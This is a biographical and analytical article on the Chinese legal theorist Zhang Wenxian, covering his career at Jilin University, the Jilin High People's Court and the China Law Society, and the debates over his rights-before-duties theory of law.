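# Zhang Wenxian (张文显): the career and legal theory of a Chinese jurist

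## Education and rise at Jilin University, 1974 to 2007

Zhang Wenxian (张文显, born 1951) is a legal theorist who spent most of his career at Jilin University in Changchun, in north-east China. He studied law there, taught it, headed the law school and became the university's Party secretary. In that post he headed the Communist Party committee that leads the university alongside its president. He later presided over the high court of Jilin province and became a vice-president of the China Law Society (中国法学会), the official, Party-led national body of legal scholars and practitioners.

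Chinese law students are most likely to know Zhang from his textbooks. Jilin University's staff profile *ZHANG Wenxian* (2020) lists sixteen textbooks on which he was chief or deputy editor, eight monographs, and 317 papers and articles. Legal theorists associate him with the rights-based theory (权利本位论), which holds that rights come before duties and that duties exist to serve rights. Jilin's law school names him first among its leading scholars in a report on its own work.

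Library catalogues are unreliable for identifying his works because several Chinese names share the spelling "Zhang Wenxian" in the Latin alphabet. Reading Length's author page for *Wenxian Zhang*, for example, lists his jurisprudence textbook alongside a 1987 book on population economics and a biographical dictionary of Chinese entrepreneurs, both by other people.

### Chinese law schools before and after 1978

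Zhang entered a field that the state had been weakening for most of two decades. In 1952 the new government reorganised the universities, leaving six institutions that taught law, according to *Legal Education in China*. One of them was the law faculty of Northeast People's University, as Jilin University was then called. The Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, a purge of supposed critics of the Party, hit legal scholars especially hard because the authorities regarded law as a political subject. In *中国法学四十年* ("Forty years of Chinese legal scholarship"), Zhang Youyu and Liu Han (1989) recall that nobody afterwards dared to discuss the presumption of innocence, the equality of citizens before the law or the independence of the courts, although the constitution contained the last two. Teachers lectured on Party policy, class struggle and political campaigns instead. After another reorganisation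 in 1963, only four specialised institutes and four university departments remained, including Jilin's, and the state capped the national intake at 1,000 to 1,500 students a year. Enrolment stopped in 1966, when the Cultural Revolution began.

Accounts differ on whether Jilin's law faculty stayed open in the years when Zhang took his first degree. R. Randle Edwards, a former director of Chinese legal studies at Columbia Law School, writes that all Chinese law faculties were closed from 1966 to the late 1970s. Jilin University School of Law, in its own *Introduction*, calls itself the only law school in China that did not suspend legal education during the Cultural Revolution. *Legal Education in China* states that by 1971 the authorities had disbanded every law school and faculty except those of Peking University and Jilin.

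The third version fits the other evidence best. China Vitae, a database of biographies of Chinese officials, lists two people who later rose to national office, Hao Chiyong and Xin Chunying, as students in Jilin's law department from 1975 to 1978. The department was therefore teaching in the middle of the decade, so Edwards's statement is too broad. Jilin's claim to have been the only survivor leaves out Peking University and is hard to reconcile with the halt to enrolment in 1966. The teaching of the early 1970s was also not a normal degree course. Universities then admitted students on the recommendation of workplaces and local Party bodies, and the national entrance examination returned only at the end of 1977. That is probably why *Legal Education in China* dates the start of undergraduate enrolment at Peking and Jilin to 1978, even though it lists both faculties as surviving in 1971.

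Kong (1989), in *中国法学四十年略论* ("A brief discussion of forty years of Chinese legal scholarship"), describes the legal scholarship of the People's Republic's first thirty years, which such students learned, as almost wholly devoted to explaining and promoting the theory of class struggle. Its central thesis was that old law and new law served opposed classes. Theorists therefore concluded that socialist law could inherit nothing from earlier law, including its court procedures, the content of its rules and its drafting techniques. In such a theory, concepts that lawyers elsewhere treat as shared across legal systems, such as legal rights, had little independent standing.

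The rebuilding of legal education began in earnest in 1979, after the Party leadership had turned to economic reform and decided that it required law. By 1988, according to Zhang Youyu and Liu Han, China had 36 law departments in comprehensive universities and 29 colleges of politics, law and policing. Between 1979 and 1987, these and other institutions produced 32,898 graduates with first degrees in law and 3,096 postgraduates, more in each case than in the previous thirty years. The students needed teachers, but few people had any recent legal training, so a 1977 graduate who stayed in the profession could expect to rise quickly, as Zhang Wenxian did.

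### Jurisprudence in a Chinese law degree

His subject was jurisprudence (法理学), the general theory of law. Sun Yat-sen University (2020), in its plan for master's students, defines it as a foundation discipline that has justice as its central value and studies the theoretical framework, general principles and basic concepts common to every branch of law. A course in contract law deals with the duties of a seller, for example, while jurisprudence deals with what a legal duty is, how it relates to a right, and where the rule gets its authority. The definition also gives the field the political task of supplying theory for building a "socialist rule-of-law state". Chinese jurisprudence textbooks therefore cover matters that an English or American course would leave to political science, such as the relation between law and Party policy.

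Jurisprudence textbook authors reach many students because of the subject's place in the curriculum. For example, the degree plan in *法学专业综合改革*, from Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School, puts jurisprudence with constitutional and civil law among the foundation courses of the first two years, before students specialise. *Legal Education in China* also lists basic legal theory in the first part of the national lawyers' examination, which the government introduced in 1986.

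When Zhang began postgraduate work, the content of this compulsory subject was unusually open to debate. Zhang Youyu and Liu Han write that teachers treated Soviet material as dogma in the early 1950s, and that leftist politics disrupted the field from the middle of that decade. After 1978, scholars separated the theory of law from political science and set up a new course called "basic theory of law" (法学基础理论). They argued over whether law could be inherited after all, how law related to policy, and whether a country should rely on the rule of law or on the rule of particular people. Zhang Wenxian's later proposal to rebuild the theory around rights and duties was part of this reconstruction.

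### Degrees and study abroad

China Vitae records that Zhang comes from Zhenping County in Henan province, graduated from Jilin University's law department in 1977 and took a master's degree in law there in 1982. (The entry wrongly places the university in Jilin City. It is in Changchun, as Jilin University's *About JLU* confirms.) According to short biographies that circulate online, he worked in a factory from 1970 and then for the Party committee of Nanyang, his home region, before entering the university in August 1974. That would make his course three years long, the same length that China Vitae gives for his near-contemporaries in the department.

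After graduating, Zhang stayed on as a teacher, and in 1979 he became a master's student. *Legal Education in China* dates the start of master's programmes in law to the same year. Jilin was among the first eight institutions authorised to award the degree, which was still rare when Zhang obtained it. China awarded 106 master's degrees in law in 1982, a figure that includes some graduates in politics and sociology. By 1989 the annual number had passed 1,100.

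According to the circulating biographies, he then studied further at Peking University in 1982–83, was a visiting scholar at Columbia Law School in New York from 1983 to 1985, and was a senior visiting scholar at the University of Washington School of Law in 1989–90. Neither China Vitae nor the Jilin profile mentions these stays, so the evidence for their dates is weaker than for the dates of his degrees.

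The Columbia dates are plausible on other grounds. Legal exchange between China and the United States was new; Edwards recalls that in 1973 only two or three American law schools had even one survey course on Chinese law. Edwards chaired the Committee on Legal Education Exchange with China from 1983 to 1991 and taught at Columbia, which made it a natural destination for a young Chinese law teacher. The overlapping dates do not establish that the committee arranged or paid for Zhang's visit. Two years in New York would have given Zhang access to Western legal philosophy at a time when Chinese teachers were still writing their first textbooks after the Soviet model. He later published a monograph on the twentieth-century schools of Western legal philosophy.

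### Department head, dean and vice-president

Zhang moved into administration after returning from New York. According to the circulating biographies, he was deputy head of the law department from 1985 to 1988, vice-dean from 1988 to 1991 and dean from 1991 to 1994, and was promoted early to full professor in 1988. China Vitae lists him as vice-dean and then dean but gives no dates. The new title in 1988 reflects the university's conversion of its law department into a School of Law that year, with the State Education Commission's approval. If the biographies' dates are right, he spent part of his time as vice-dean in Seattle.

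Some years later, Zhang and Zhou Qifeng, then the university's president, described the powers of Jilin's schools in an article about a new university charter. They wrote that a school drew up its own development plan and teaching programmes, organised research, proposed how many students to admit each year, decided on the appointment and management of its staff, and spent the funds that the university allotted to it. It could give an opinion on student discipline, but higher authorities made the decision. These rules postdate Zhang's deanship, and he and Zhou present them as part of a gradual transfer of authority from the centre to the schools, so a dean in the early 1990s probably had less freedom over money and appointments. He would still have had a large say in what the school taught and which research it pursued. The School of Law today describes the rights-based theory as the foundation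 of its academic strategy.

According to commonly reported dates, Zhang was a vice-president of the university and a member of its Party committee from 1994 to 2002. China Vitae confirms that he was a vice-president but gives no dates. A Chinese vice-president's authority depends on the portfolio. Under the Jilin charter, the president had overall charge of the administration, each vice-president was responsible for part of it, and the functional departments carried out their decisions. Zhang's seat on the Party committee also gave him a vote on university-wide matters well beyond the field of law.

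While vice-president, he also completed a doctorate in Marxist philosophy at Jilin. The Jilin profile calls him a "Doctor of Philosophy", which here refers to the discipline rather than the general PhD title. Chinese universities had offered doctoral programmes in law since 1984, but they awarded only 98 law doctorates in 1994.

### Party secretary

Circulating biographies date Zhang's term as Party secretary of Jilin University from 2002 to 2007. The best evidence placing him in the post on a specific date is his article *社会主义法治理念导言* ("Introduction to the socialist idea of the rule of law"), published in the law journal 法学家 ("The Jurist") in October 2006, which lists him as the university's Party secretary (Zhang 2006).

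By law, the president of a Chinese university works "under the leadership of the Party committee", which is headed by the Party secretary. The national leadership takes a close interest in who becomes secretary. When Fudan University in Shanghai changed secretaries in September 2011, Fudan University (2011) reported that the Party's Central Committee had made the appointment. An official of its Organisation Department, which handles senior personnel, read out the decision, and the minister of education spoke at the meeting. Jilin, like Fudan, answers directly to the Ministry of Education, and its secretary holds an office of comparable standing.

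Zhang and Zhou thought that the national Higher Education Law left the boundary between the two offices too vague, so they tried to define it in the charter. The Party committee was to discuss and decide major questions and important appointments, while the president was the university's legal representative and ran the administration. Separate rules of procedure set out which business belonged to the full Party committee, to its smaller standing committee, and to the regular meetings that the president and the secretary each held. Both offices had a role in appointing faculty heads, who coordinated groups of related schools. The Party committee chose the person and the president issued the appointment.

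Under this arrangement, Zhang, as secretary, led the committee that collectively decided the university's direction and its senior personnel, while Zhou managed teaching, research and budgets day to day. Much the same division still exists. Jilin University (2024) reported that on 1 March 2024 the secretary chaired the Party standing committee, which studied recent instructions from Xi Jinping, while the president held a separate meeting on international cooperation, student training and research prizes.

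The way the university adopted the charter is better evidence of where final authority lay. Its leaders considered putting the text to the staff congress, the elected assembly of employees, but rejected this because they regarded it as a channel for participation that lacked supreme authority. A specially convened body would also have lacked that authority, because the Party committee would have created it. They chose to have the university's Party congress adopt the charter after the staff congress and an advisory council had reviewed it. Between Party congresses, the Party committee could amend parts of the charter if it reported the changes to the next congress.

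Other provisions limited administrators' control over scholarship. The charter gave academic committees at university, faculty and school level their own powers, and the committees' rules barred a dean from chairing the academic committee of his own school. Schools could also set up councils of professors, which Zhang and Zhou considered especially useful because administrators were coming to dominate the official academic bodies. The charter listed rights for staff and students as well as duties. Employees had a right to a fair evaluation, to information on major decisions and to apply for a remedy, which Zhang and Zhou justify with the legal maxim that there is no right without a remedy. These provisions may reflect Zhang's work as a rights theorist, although he and Zhou credit the text to the collective work of the university. Their article describes a reform they led themselves, and it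 cannot show how often a dean or a professor prevailed against the Party committee in practice.

Zhang stayed active in his subject throughout. Jilin University's project to renew the teaching of legal theory, *法学理论教育创新的研究与实践* (2005), won a second-class teaching award, with Zhang listed first in a team of five. The 2006 article discussed a campaign that the Party was then running among judges, prosecutors and police. The first of the campaign's five principles was governing the country by law, and the last was the leadership of the Party. According to the article's abstract, the campaign's formula rightly stressed the Chinese and socialist character of the rule of law and corrected mistaken tendencies in current debate. A Party secretary could hardly have published a different view, so the article is weak evidence of what Zhang thought as a scholar.

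In 2007 he left the university for the Jilin High People's Court, and by 2010 he was the court's president (Xi'an Jiaotong University School of Law, *Higher Court President Appointed Adjunct Professor*, 2010).

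## Rights before duties: his theory, textbooks and journal work, 1988 to 2009

In 1988, while still rising through the administration of Jilin's law department, Zhang began the work that made his name as a theorist. That June the department helped convene a national conference in Changchun on the basic categories of legal scholarship, the concepts from which scholars build a theory of law. Zhang (1991), in *论法学的范畴意识、范畴体系与基石范畴* ("On category consciousness, category systems and cornerstone categories in legal scholarship"), recalls that the participants agreed almost unanimously to rebuild legal theory around rights and duties. In *论法理学的更新* ("On the renewal of jurisprudence"), Tong Zhiwei (1998), a critic of the resulting theory, also traces it to Changchun, but writes only that "some scholars" reached a consensus there.

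Others had the idea before Zhang. Huang Tao (2018), in *走向個體化的權利時代* ("Towards an age of individualised rights"), notes that young teachers from the Southwest College of Political Science and Law presented a paper on the nature of rights at a conference in Suzhou in October 1986. Zhang himself credited an older Jilin professor, Zhang Guangbo, who had called rights and duties the core of law in the early 1980s. But Zhang Guangbo still saw a right as a lawful means of realising the interests of the ruling class. Huang finds much the same formula in a 1988 article by Zhang Wenxian, who wrote in another article that year that legal scholarship should become the study of rights. Huang thinks the change looks hasty, and he credits Zheng Chengliang, another Jilin theorist, with the first systematic statement of the idea, published in 1989. Zhang Wenxian published fuller versions in 1990.

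### Why a theory of law needs a central pair

Other scholars called Chinese legal scholarship "infantile", and Zhang accepted the description. In the 1991 article he blamed this on a shortage of well-defined concepts. Without them, he argued, jurists can only annotate statutes and officials' speeches, and they misunderstand one another because they use the same word in different senses.

Zhang sorts legal concepts by how much they cover. "Plaintiff" and "criminal" are ordinary categories because each covers one kind of person. "Legal subject" is a basic category because it covers everyone who can hold rights and duties. He places a cornerstone category (基石范畴) above these, which gives the others their meaning and distinguishes one school of thought from another. His model for it is surplus value, the concept on which Marx built his political economy.

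Zhang writes that Chinese jurists of the class-struggle years had used "class character" as their cornerstone, often without realising it. He blames both the Party's mistaken line of those years and the jurists who copied Soviet theory. Although he does not reject class analysis, he argues that it applies to every social science, so a discipline that rests on it alone cannot explain what is peculiar to law.

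Zhang thinks rights and duties can explain how law operates. Legislators assign them, administrators put them into effect, and courts settle doubts about them or restore them after a breach. He also defines other legal concepts in terms of rights and duties. A legal norm grants a right or imposes a duty, and a legal relation connects people through rights and duties. Legal responsibility is a further duty that arises when someone breaches an original one. For example, a seller who fails to deliver has to compensate the buyer.

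The main alternative to rights as the cornerstone of legal theory was the rule. Zhang objects that a theorist who reduces law to commands of the form "if A, then B, otherwise C" sees people only as objects of control. A right always belongs to somebody, so a theorist who starts from rights has to consider the people who act under the law and whom the law should benefit. Starting from rights also lets an observer ask which groups hold the rights and which carry the burdens.

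Zhang's last argument follows the method of *Capital*, which Marx began with the commodity. Under this method, a starting point should be the simplest and most common thing in the field, contain the germ of all the field's conflicts, and come first in history. Zhang cites Engels, who wrote that people living under clan custom drew no distinction between rights and duties, and infers that law began when the two separated. He cautions that rights and duties capture the core of law, and that it is a misunderstanding to equate them with the whole of it.

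### What it means for rights to come first

The claim that rights come first is a separate step, because a jurist could accept all this and still rank duties above rights, or refuse to rank them. In a 1990 article that Huang quotes, Zhang defines it as a claim about a state's system of legal rights and duties, in which rights are the "starting point, axis or centre of gravity". Zheng's version is more demanding. He holds that duties are necessary only to secure everyone's equal basic rights, and that a legislator can justify a new duty only by its benefit to those rights.

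To support the ranking, Zhang argued in 1991 that law before capitalism generally stressed duties and slighted rights, and that its chief or even only value was the order that slave-owners and landlords wanted. Modern law, he wrote, starts from people's political, economic, cultural and social rights and adds the duties needed to protect them. His Chinese example is imperial law, which in his view reduced the whole legal mechanism to conviction and punishment, so that its jurists had no concept of a citizen or of human rights. The generalisation suits imperial penal codes better than Roman private law, under which owners and creditors could sue in their own names. It matters to his theory because he called the movement from duties to rights a law of legal development in the title of one of his 1990 articles, and if he is right, a socialist state that puts rights first is following the general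 course of legal history.

Supporters also tied the theory to economic reform. Lin Zhe (1992), in *权利本位——市场经济发展的必然要求* ("Rights first: an inevitable requirement of the development of the market economy"), starts from Marx's early view that legislators should discover the law already present in social relations, as natural scientists discover laws of nature. On that view, a legislature in a growing market economy has to recognise the rights the market depends on.

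In practice, the ranking supports a presumption that the law allows whatever it does not forbid. Zheng provided a basis for this in 1988, when he defined freedom in law as the area in which the law does not restrict a person's conduct. If a duty needs a justification and a freedom does not, a person is free to act where the law is silent. Guo Daohui, another legal theorist, went further in 1991, arguing that no legislature can list every right and that jurists may therefore infer rights that are implied by a statute, left out of it or unforeseen by its drafters.

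### The case for duties

Zhang Hengshan, later deputy head of the politics and law department at the Central Party School, was the most persistent opponent of putting rights before duties. From 1989 he argued that a right does not by itself compel anyone, so a statute that only declared rights would not work. It also had to give somebody a duty that an official could enforce.

He gave the argument a deeper basis under his pen name, Bei Yue. In *法律义务的合理性依据* ("The grounds of the reasonableness of legal duties"), Bei Yue (1996) imagines people living together without a state. They turn the requirements of living and working together into shared duties, and each person gains rights by accepting and performing them, so duties are the test of whether a right is legitimate. Bei Yue warns that governments can impose arbitrary duties and keep enforcing old ones after the conditions that justified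 them have gone. A few duties, such as raising one's children, never lapse. In *良知义务与理性"应当"之别* ("The difference between the duty of conscience and the rational 'ought'"), Zhang Hengshan (2007) traces legal duty to conscience and rejects the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's view that a legal duty exists because of the sanction attached to it.

Suppose a bookseller puts a table of second-hand books on the pavement outside the shop, no statute or local rule mentions such tables, and an official orders the table removed. On a rights-first reading, the bookseller needs no permission, and the official has to point to a rule against the table or to an existing right that it infringes, such as a pedestrian's right of way. On Zhang Hengshan's duties-first reading, the official would first ask what people who share a street owe one another. If the table leaves plenty of room, the bookseller has broken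 no duty and may keep it there. If it forces wheelchair users into the road, the bookseller never had a right to put it there, whatever the statutes say. Both readings protect a harmless table, but they differ over an obstructive one when the written law is silent, because only the duties-first reader can rely on an obligation that no legislator has enacted.

To some extent the two men were answering different questions. Zhang Hengshan's point about enforcement concerns how law works, and Zhang Wenxian could accept it, since he too thought that rights need duties to protect them. But he denied that duties are the purpose of the system.

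Zhang Hengshan also accused the rights-based theorists of treating rights as prior to law when they praised them but as products of law when they defined them, an objection that is harder to answer. Zhang Wenxian's definition is open to this charge because it describes a right as a means, "provided for or implied in" legal norms, of obtaining an interest through relatively free action or inaction. If legislators create rights, rights cannot easily serve as an independent standard for what legislators may do. Huang attributes the inconsistency partly to the political climate, in which theorists could defend individual choice only within the limits of enacted law.

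### Neither first, or a different pair

Orthodox Marxist writers rejected ranking either rights or duties first. They held that rights and duties form a unity, that their distribution depends on the economy and the interests of the ruling class, and that under socialism the interests of the individual, society and the state basically coincide. Some called the rights-based theory an outdated Western import that could endanger Chinese society.

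Zhang had already conceded in 1988 that rights and duties go together, but he argued that some legal systems connect them around duties and others around rights. This answers the argument from unity, since two things can always occur together while one exists for the sake of the other. He replied to the charge that the theory was bourgeois by calling socialist law "a new type of rights-based law" in the subtitle of a 1990 article. The real disagreement is over the assumption that interests coincide under socialism. When a citizen's interest conflicts with the state's, a court needs some way to decide between them, and the doctrine of unity does not provide one.

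The charge carried some risk. In June 1989 the Southwest group published *法学变革论* ("On the transformation of legal scholarship"), which also put rights at the centre. In a dialogue about the book, published in translation in the Japanese journal 比較法学 ("Comparative Law"), Si Zhe and Li Xia say that it was cut short almost at once and labelled a "representative work of liberalisation". In his 1991 article, Zhang briefly rebukes people who alter legal concepts, whether to promote "liberalisation" or to defend "rigidity". The same pressure may partly explain his careful Marxist vocabulary.

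Xie Pengcheng (1992) wrote in *权利义务四论* ("Four essays on rights and duties") that the main dispute had died down. Xie offered a milder view, in which rights and duties each perform part of the same basic function. In property law, for example, the right marks out the owner's interest and encourages its use, while the duty keeps everyone else away.

In a related argument, Zhang wrote in 1991 that the holders of human rights are chiefly individuals. Lu Deshan objected the next year that this left out collective human rights. Zhang replied that human rights are only one kind of right, and that collective human rights belong to international law. He thought that within a country, jurists should concentrate on the individual.

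Other critics thought Zhang had chosen the wrong pair. Guo Daohui (1990), in *试论权利与权力的对立统一* ("On the unity of opposites between rights and power"), treated the citizen's rights and the state's power as a basic pair in their own right. Tong Zhiwei (1999) went further in *再论法理学的更新* ("More on the renewal of jurisprudence") and called the conflict between rights and power the most fundamental one in law. Tong also appealed to the opening of *Capital*, but he drew a different lesson from it, that Marx chose the commodity by observation and spent only a few lines defending the choice.

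This objection exposes a real gap. The 1991 article groups an official's powers with rights and an official's responsibilities with duties. Yet a police officer who may arrest a suspect does not hold that power for personal benefit and often has no choice about using it. Qin Qianhong (2002), in *评法权宪法论之法理基础* ("On the jurisprudential basis of Tong's constitutional theory"), praised the originality of Tong's own replacement but found its method, categories and central concept in need of repair. Liu Yang later tried to accommodate both pairs in *基本法律概念的构建与诠释* ("The construction and interpretation of basic legal concepts"), which draws on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. Liu's scheme has eight concepts: right, duty, power, liability and the negation of each.

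Zhang Ligang, a lecturer at Shandong Police College, raised the objection from inequality in 2010. He accepted that rights-based theory had been progressive in the age of free competition, but argued that it ignored how wealth affects people's freedom to bargain, and that Western states had since corrected it with labour law and other social legislation. If he is right, legal history went beyond putting rights first, and Zhang Wenxian's account of its direction is incomplete.

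### Monographs on categories and Western legal philosophy

Zhang gathered his theory into *法学基本范畴研究* ("A study of the basic categories of legal scholarship"), which China University of Political Science and Law Press published in 1993. The same press published his book on the categories of legal philosophy in 2001. In an article that year, Zhang and Yu Ning presented rights-based theory as a "paradigm" that had replaced class struggle and might be the beginning of a Chinese school of legal philosophy.

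His other main subject was the legal philosophy of Europe and the United States. VIAF's *Zhang, Wenxian, 1951-*, an international library record, lists a book on contemporary Western legal philosophy. Law Press published his study of currents in twentieth-century Western legal philosophy in 2006, and Liaoning People's Publishing House published his *General Theory of Legal Philosophy* in 2009. He was also the principal translator of the first Chinese edition of *The Concept of Law* (1996), by the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

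His reading of foreign work shaped his method. By 1991 he was distinguishing Western schools of legal thought, from natural law to legal positivism, by the concept each took as its cornerstone. Huang compares Zhang's close attention to the meanings of legal words with analytical jurisprudence, Hart's tradition. The Southwest group, by contrast, approached rights mainly through the history of ideas and social theory.

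### The textbook

Most law students met these ideas in *Jurisprudence* (法理学), the textbook Zhang edited, which first appeared in 1999. Jilin dates the second edition to 2003, while Reading Length's catalogue lists 2004. Higher Education Press published the second edition, as well as the fourth in 2011 and the fifth in 2018.

In its application for the 2005 teaching prize, Jilin said that more than 1.4 million copies had been printed since 1999 and that the book was the most widely used undergraduate text in the field. The applicants had an interest in a high figure. Huang, who taught in Shanghai and criticises histories of the subject for concentrating on Jilin, is a more independent source, and he also describes it as the most widely used jurisprudence textbook. He reports that people call it the "red book". The Ministry of Education gave it a first-class textbook award in 2002.

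According to Huang, the definition of a right in Zhang's 1993 monograph was still in the fifth edition 25 years later and had become the prevailing view in Chinese jurisprudence. Students in a compulsory course thus learned it as standard doctrine, although Zhang Hengshan had attacked it as inconsistent.

Zhang edited other textbooks for particular readers, including one for students at Party schools. He led the revision of *Marxist Jurisprudence*, a 1993 text that Higher Education Press reissued in 2003 for postgraduates. The Party's central leadership then appointed him chief expert for a law textbook in its programme to renew Marxist theory. The grant was 800,000 yuan, compared with 40,000 for his work on *Jurisprudence* under the national textbook plan. According to the prize application, the programme was the first since 1949 in which the central leadership directly organised the writing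 of textbooks.

### The 2005 prize and the Jilin journal

The second-class teaching prize was for a project that Zhang led with Ma Xinfu, Yao Jianzong, Deng Zhenglai and Huang Wenyi from October 2000 to October 2004. A provincial panel had supported an application for the special class, the highest national grade.

The team had found that undergraduate, master's and doctoral students were often taking much the same course under different names, so it designed a separate programme for each level. Zhang proposed a course on the philosophical problems in particular branches of law. Deng had postgraduates translate and discuss English texts line by line. In an open forum, students argued about current controversies such as euthanasia and whether people with AIDS had a right to marry. The forum met 36 times in about two years.

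Postgraduates also did most of the editing of the Jilin journal *Law and Social Development* (法制与社会发展), an arrangement the university copied from leading American law schools. Zhang directed Jilin's centre for theoretical legal research at the time, and the applicants counted the journal among the project's training facilities. They did not name its chief editor, and Jilin University's 2020 profile of Zhang lists no journal editorship, so his confirmed editorial work is on textbooks and other books.

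The same profile, dated 2 July 2020, also lists 32 co-authored or edited books and two translations. These totals cover his whole career up to that date. According to the profile, his most representative works have consistently been among the ten most cited in Chinese law, based on figures from the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index. The ten articles selected in the profile all date from 2012 or later, long after he had developed his rights-based theory.

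## Court president and China Law Society leader, from 2007

A year before Zhang joined the Jilin High People's Court, its judges had to study the "socialist idea of the rule of law", the subject of his 2006 article. Luo Gan, who headed the Party commission in charge of courts, prosecutors and police, had set out the doctrine at a seminar that April. Its five principles were governing the country by law, enforcing the law for the people, fairness and justice, serving the overall situation, and the leadership of the Party. "The overall situation" means the Party's main tasks at the time, such as economic growth or social stability.

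Suppose dismissed workers sue the largest employer in a small town for unpaid wages, and immediate payment would bankrupt it. A judge who looked only at the statute would order payment, but one who also served the overall situation might press the workers to accept instalments. Luo's list does not rank its parts for such a case, and under the last part, the Party decides which takes priority.

The journal's editors probably wrote the abstract of Zhang's 2006 article, since it explains why "this journal" had invited experts to write on the subject. His choice of subjects is a better guide to his position than the abstract. Earlier in 2006 he had published an article on legal institutions for a "socialist harmonious society", a slogan of Hu Jintao, then the Party leader. He was writing on the leadership's themes before he held any national legal office.

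### The Jilin High People's Court

According to the circulating biographies, Zhang joined the court in 2007 as its Party secretary and vice-president, became president in 2008 and left in 2013. The provincial people's congress elects the court's president, which probably explains why he did not take the title immediately. He was a second-class grand judge, the third highest of twelve ranks and the usual one for a provincial high court president. A provincial high court hears appeals and supervises every lower court in the province, so its president works more as a manager than as a trial judge.

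In July 2008, jurists argued in a Beijing newspaper about the direction of court reform. Yu Zhong describes the exchange in *如何評價賀衛方、陳忠林等關於司法改革方向的爭論* (2008) ("How to assess the dispute between He Weifang, Chen Zhonglin and others over judicial reform"). He Weifang, a law professor, wrote that courts could not be just while they obeyed local officials, and that some people wanted to give up a decade of professionalisation for "popular" justice. Chen Zhonglin replied that training judges' consciences should come before training their technique, and making the courts more democratic before making them more professional.

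Zhang also spoke publicly about this loss of confidence. The headline of a September 2009 interview with him linked the public's readiness to doubt judges to the courts' low credibility. In an October 2010 lecture at Xi'an Jiaotong University School of Law, he argued that China had become a "lawsuit society", in which people routinely take disputes to court, and proposed reforms to help judges cope. Distrust and frequent litigation make each other worse, because more lawsuits mean more losing parties, and losers who distrust the judge are more likely to appeal or petition officials. Neither diagnosis commits Zhang to He's remedy or Chen's, and as the court's Party secretary he could hardly have called for judicial independence in He's terms.

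In 2012, while still president, he drew on this experience in an article in *Law and Social Development* on the foundations of a judicial theory for Chinese socialism. Its title marks a shift from presenting the priority of rights as the general direction of legal history to seeking a theory specific to China's courts. Law Press published his book *Practical Rationality of Judiciary* in 2016. He also became director and chief scientist of a national research centre for "judicial civilisation".

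### The China Law Society

Zhang's main office after the court was in the China Law Society. Its charter, *中国法学会章程* (2019), classes it as a "people's organisation", an academic body and part of the "political-legal front", the Party's name for the courts, police and related institutions. Article 3 requires the Society to agree with the Party's Central Committee on political positions, while Article 4 allows it to act "independently" within the law and the charter. These provisions are consistent only if "independently" means that the Society can organise its own work but cannot take a different political line.

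Individual members need some legal knowledge or experience and some research ability, and they must resist "erroneous" views. Delegates meet every five years to elect a council, which elects the president and vice-presidents. The Society's funds come from the state, membership fees and donations. It organises research, helps to draft and assess legislation, runs journals and takes part in legal education.

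Separate national associations cover the branches of legal scholarship. Each has its own legal personality, but the Society supervises its finances, personnel, Party work and foreign donations. An association must get the Society's consent before it changes its leaders, amends its charter or holds an important academic event. Legal Daily's *中国法学会立法学研究会第四次会员大会暨2026年学术年会在上海开幕* (2026) describes a conference of the association for legislative studies. More than 500 people attended, and the association's new council has Xu Anbiao as president. Xu is also a vice-president of the Society and sits on the national legislature's Constitution and Law Committee. His association edits special reports meant to be useful to lawmakers, so its research can reach them directly.

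Politicians hold the Society's highest post, the presidency. Chen Wenqing, president since January 2025, is a member of the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership. Xinhua's *2026年“百名法学家百场报告会”组委会会议在京召开 陈文清出席会议并讲话* (2026) describes a meeting at which Chen told the organisers of a public lecture programme by jurists that their first political task was to promote Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law, the official name for the present leader's legal doctrine. Legal Daily reported that in November 2026 the Society's leaders discussed stricter Party discipline within the organisation and their response to an inspection by the central authorities.

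### Zhang's posts and their powers

Zhang became a vice-president of the Society in November 2013. According to a Jilin University profile from July 2020, he also headed the Society's academic committee, belonged to its Party group, the Party's leading body inside the organisation, and was president of the China Association for Legal Education. At some point he also led the research association for jurisprudence. The profile omits that post, so he may already have given it up. He had done so by September 2026, when Legal Daily identified Li Lin, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, as the research association's president.

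In December 2019 Zhejiang University founded an institute for the study of state institutions with Zhang as director, and he became a senior professor at the university's Guanghua Law School. The institute opened less than two months after a Central Committee meeting on the same subject. Zhang kept his chair at Jilin.

| Post | Dates for which there is evidence | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president, China Law Society | November 2013 to at least July 2020 | Probably ended, at the latest with the change of leaders in January 2025 |
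| Head of the Society's academic committee | July 2020 and January 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| President, jurisprudence research association | Uncertain | Ended |
| President, China Association for Legal Education | July 2020 | Unconfirmed |
| Director of the institute at Zhejiang University | From December 2019 | Unconfirmed |
| Senior professor, Jilin University | 2017 to at least January 2025 | Probably current |

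Under the charter, the academic committee assesses the Society's research plans, helps choose its major projects and judge the results, and helps select prize-winning jurists and publications. It also advises on whether to set up a new national association. The Society's leaders nominate the committee's members, who must be "politically firm" as well as eminent in their fields. Because the committee's role is advisory, its head has more influence over academic reputations than over the Society's policy.

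Zhang's reviewing posts outside the Society probably mattered more to law schools. According to the Jilin profile, he convened the law panels of the National Social Science Fund, the state's main source of social science research grants, and of the State Council body that assesses whether universities may award postgraduate degrees. He held similar positions in law for the Ministry of Education's social science committee and the national committee on postdoctoral researchers. A convener does not decide alone, and the profile does not record how the panels voted. Still, few other scholars can have had a say at the same time in which legal research received funding, which schools trained doctoral students and which authors won prizes.

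The citation figures that Jilin offers as proof of Zhang's standing reflect his position as well as his ideas, because junior scholars had good reason to cite a man who convened the panels that judged them. Four of the ten articles Jilin selects appeared in *China Legal Science*, which the Society publishes. But the journal is among the most prestigious in Chinese law, and Zhang had published there in 1990, long before he held office in the Society.

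### The rule of law as a way of governing

In November 2013 the Central Committee made modernising "national governance" a general goal of reform. Zhang argued that governance becomes modern by coming under law. He developed the argument in a 2014 article in *China Legal Science* and summarised it for the newspaper Guangming Daily, in a report by Yin Hong and Wang Yiyin, *用法治打造现代版国家治理* (2014) ("Using the rule of law to build a modern form of national governance"). In a modern state, he said, the rule of law is the "basic way" of governing. The Party had given law a "basic" role when it adopted law-based government as a strategy in 1997, and Zhang thought that role had since become "decisive".

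Candidates had recently used bribes to win seats in Hunan's provincial people's congress, in an election held in the city of Hengyang. Commenting on the case, Zhang said that some leading officials were infatuated with the supremacy of power and still made decisions on impulse, while others did not know how to use the law or did not dare to. He proposed that the Party lead legislation, guarantee enforcement, support the courts and be the first to obey the law. Getting the Party to obey the law is the difficult part, because his proposal includes no outside body that could enforce that duty.

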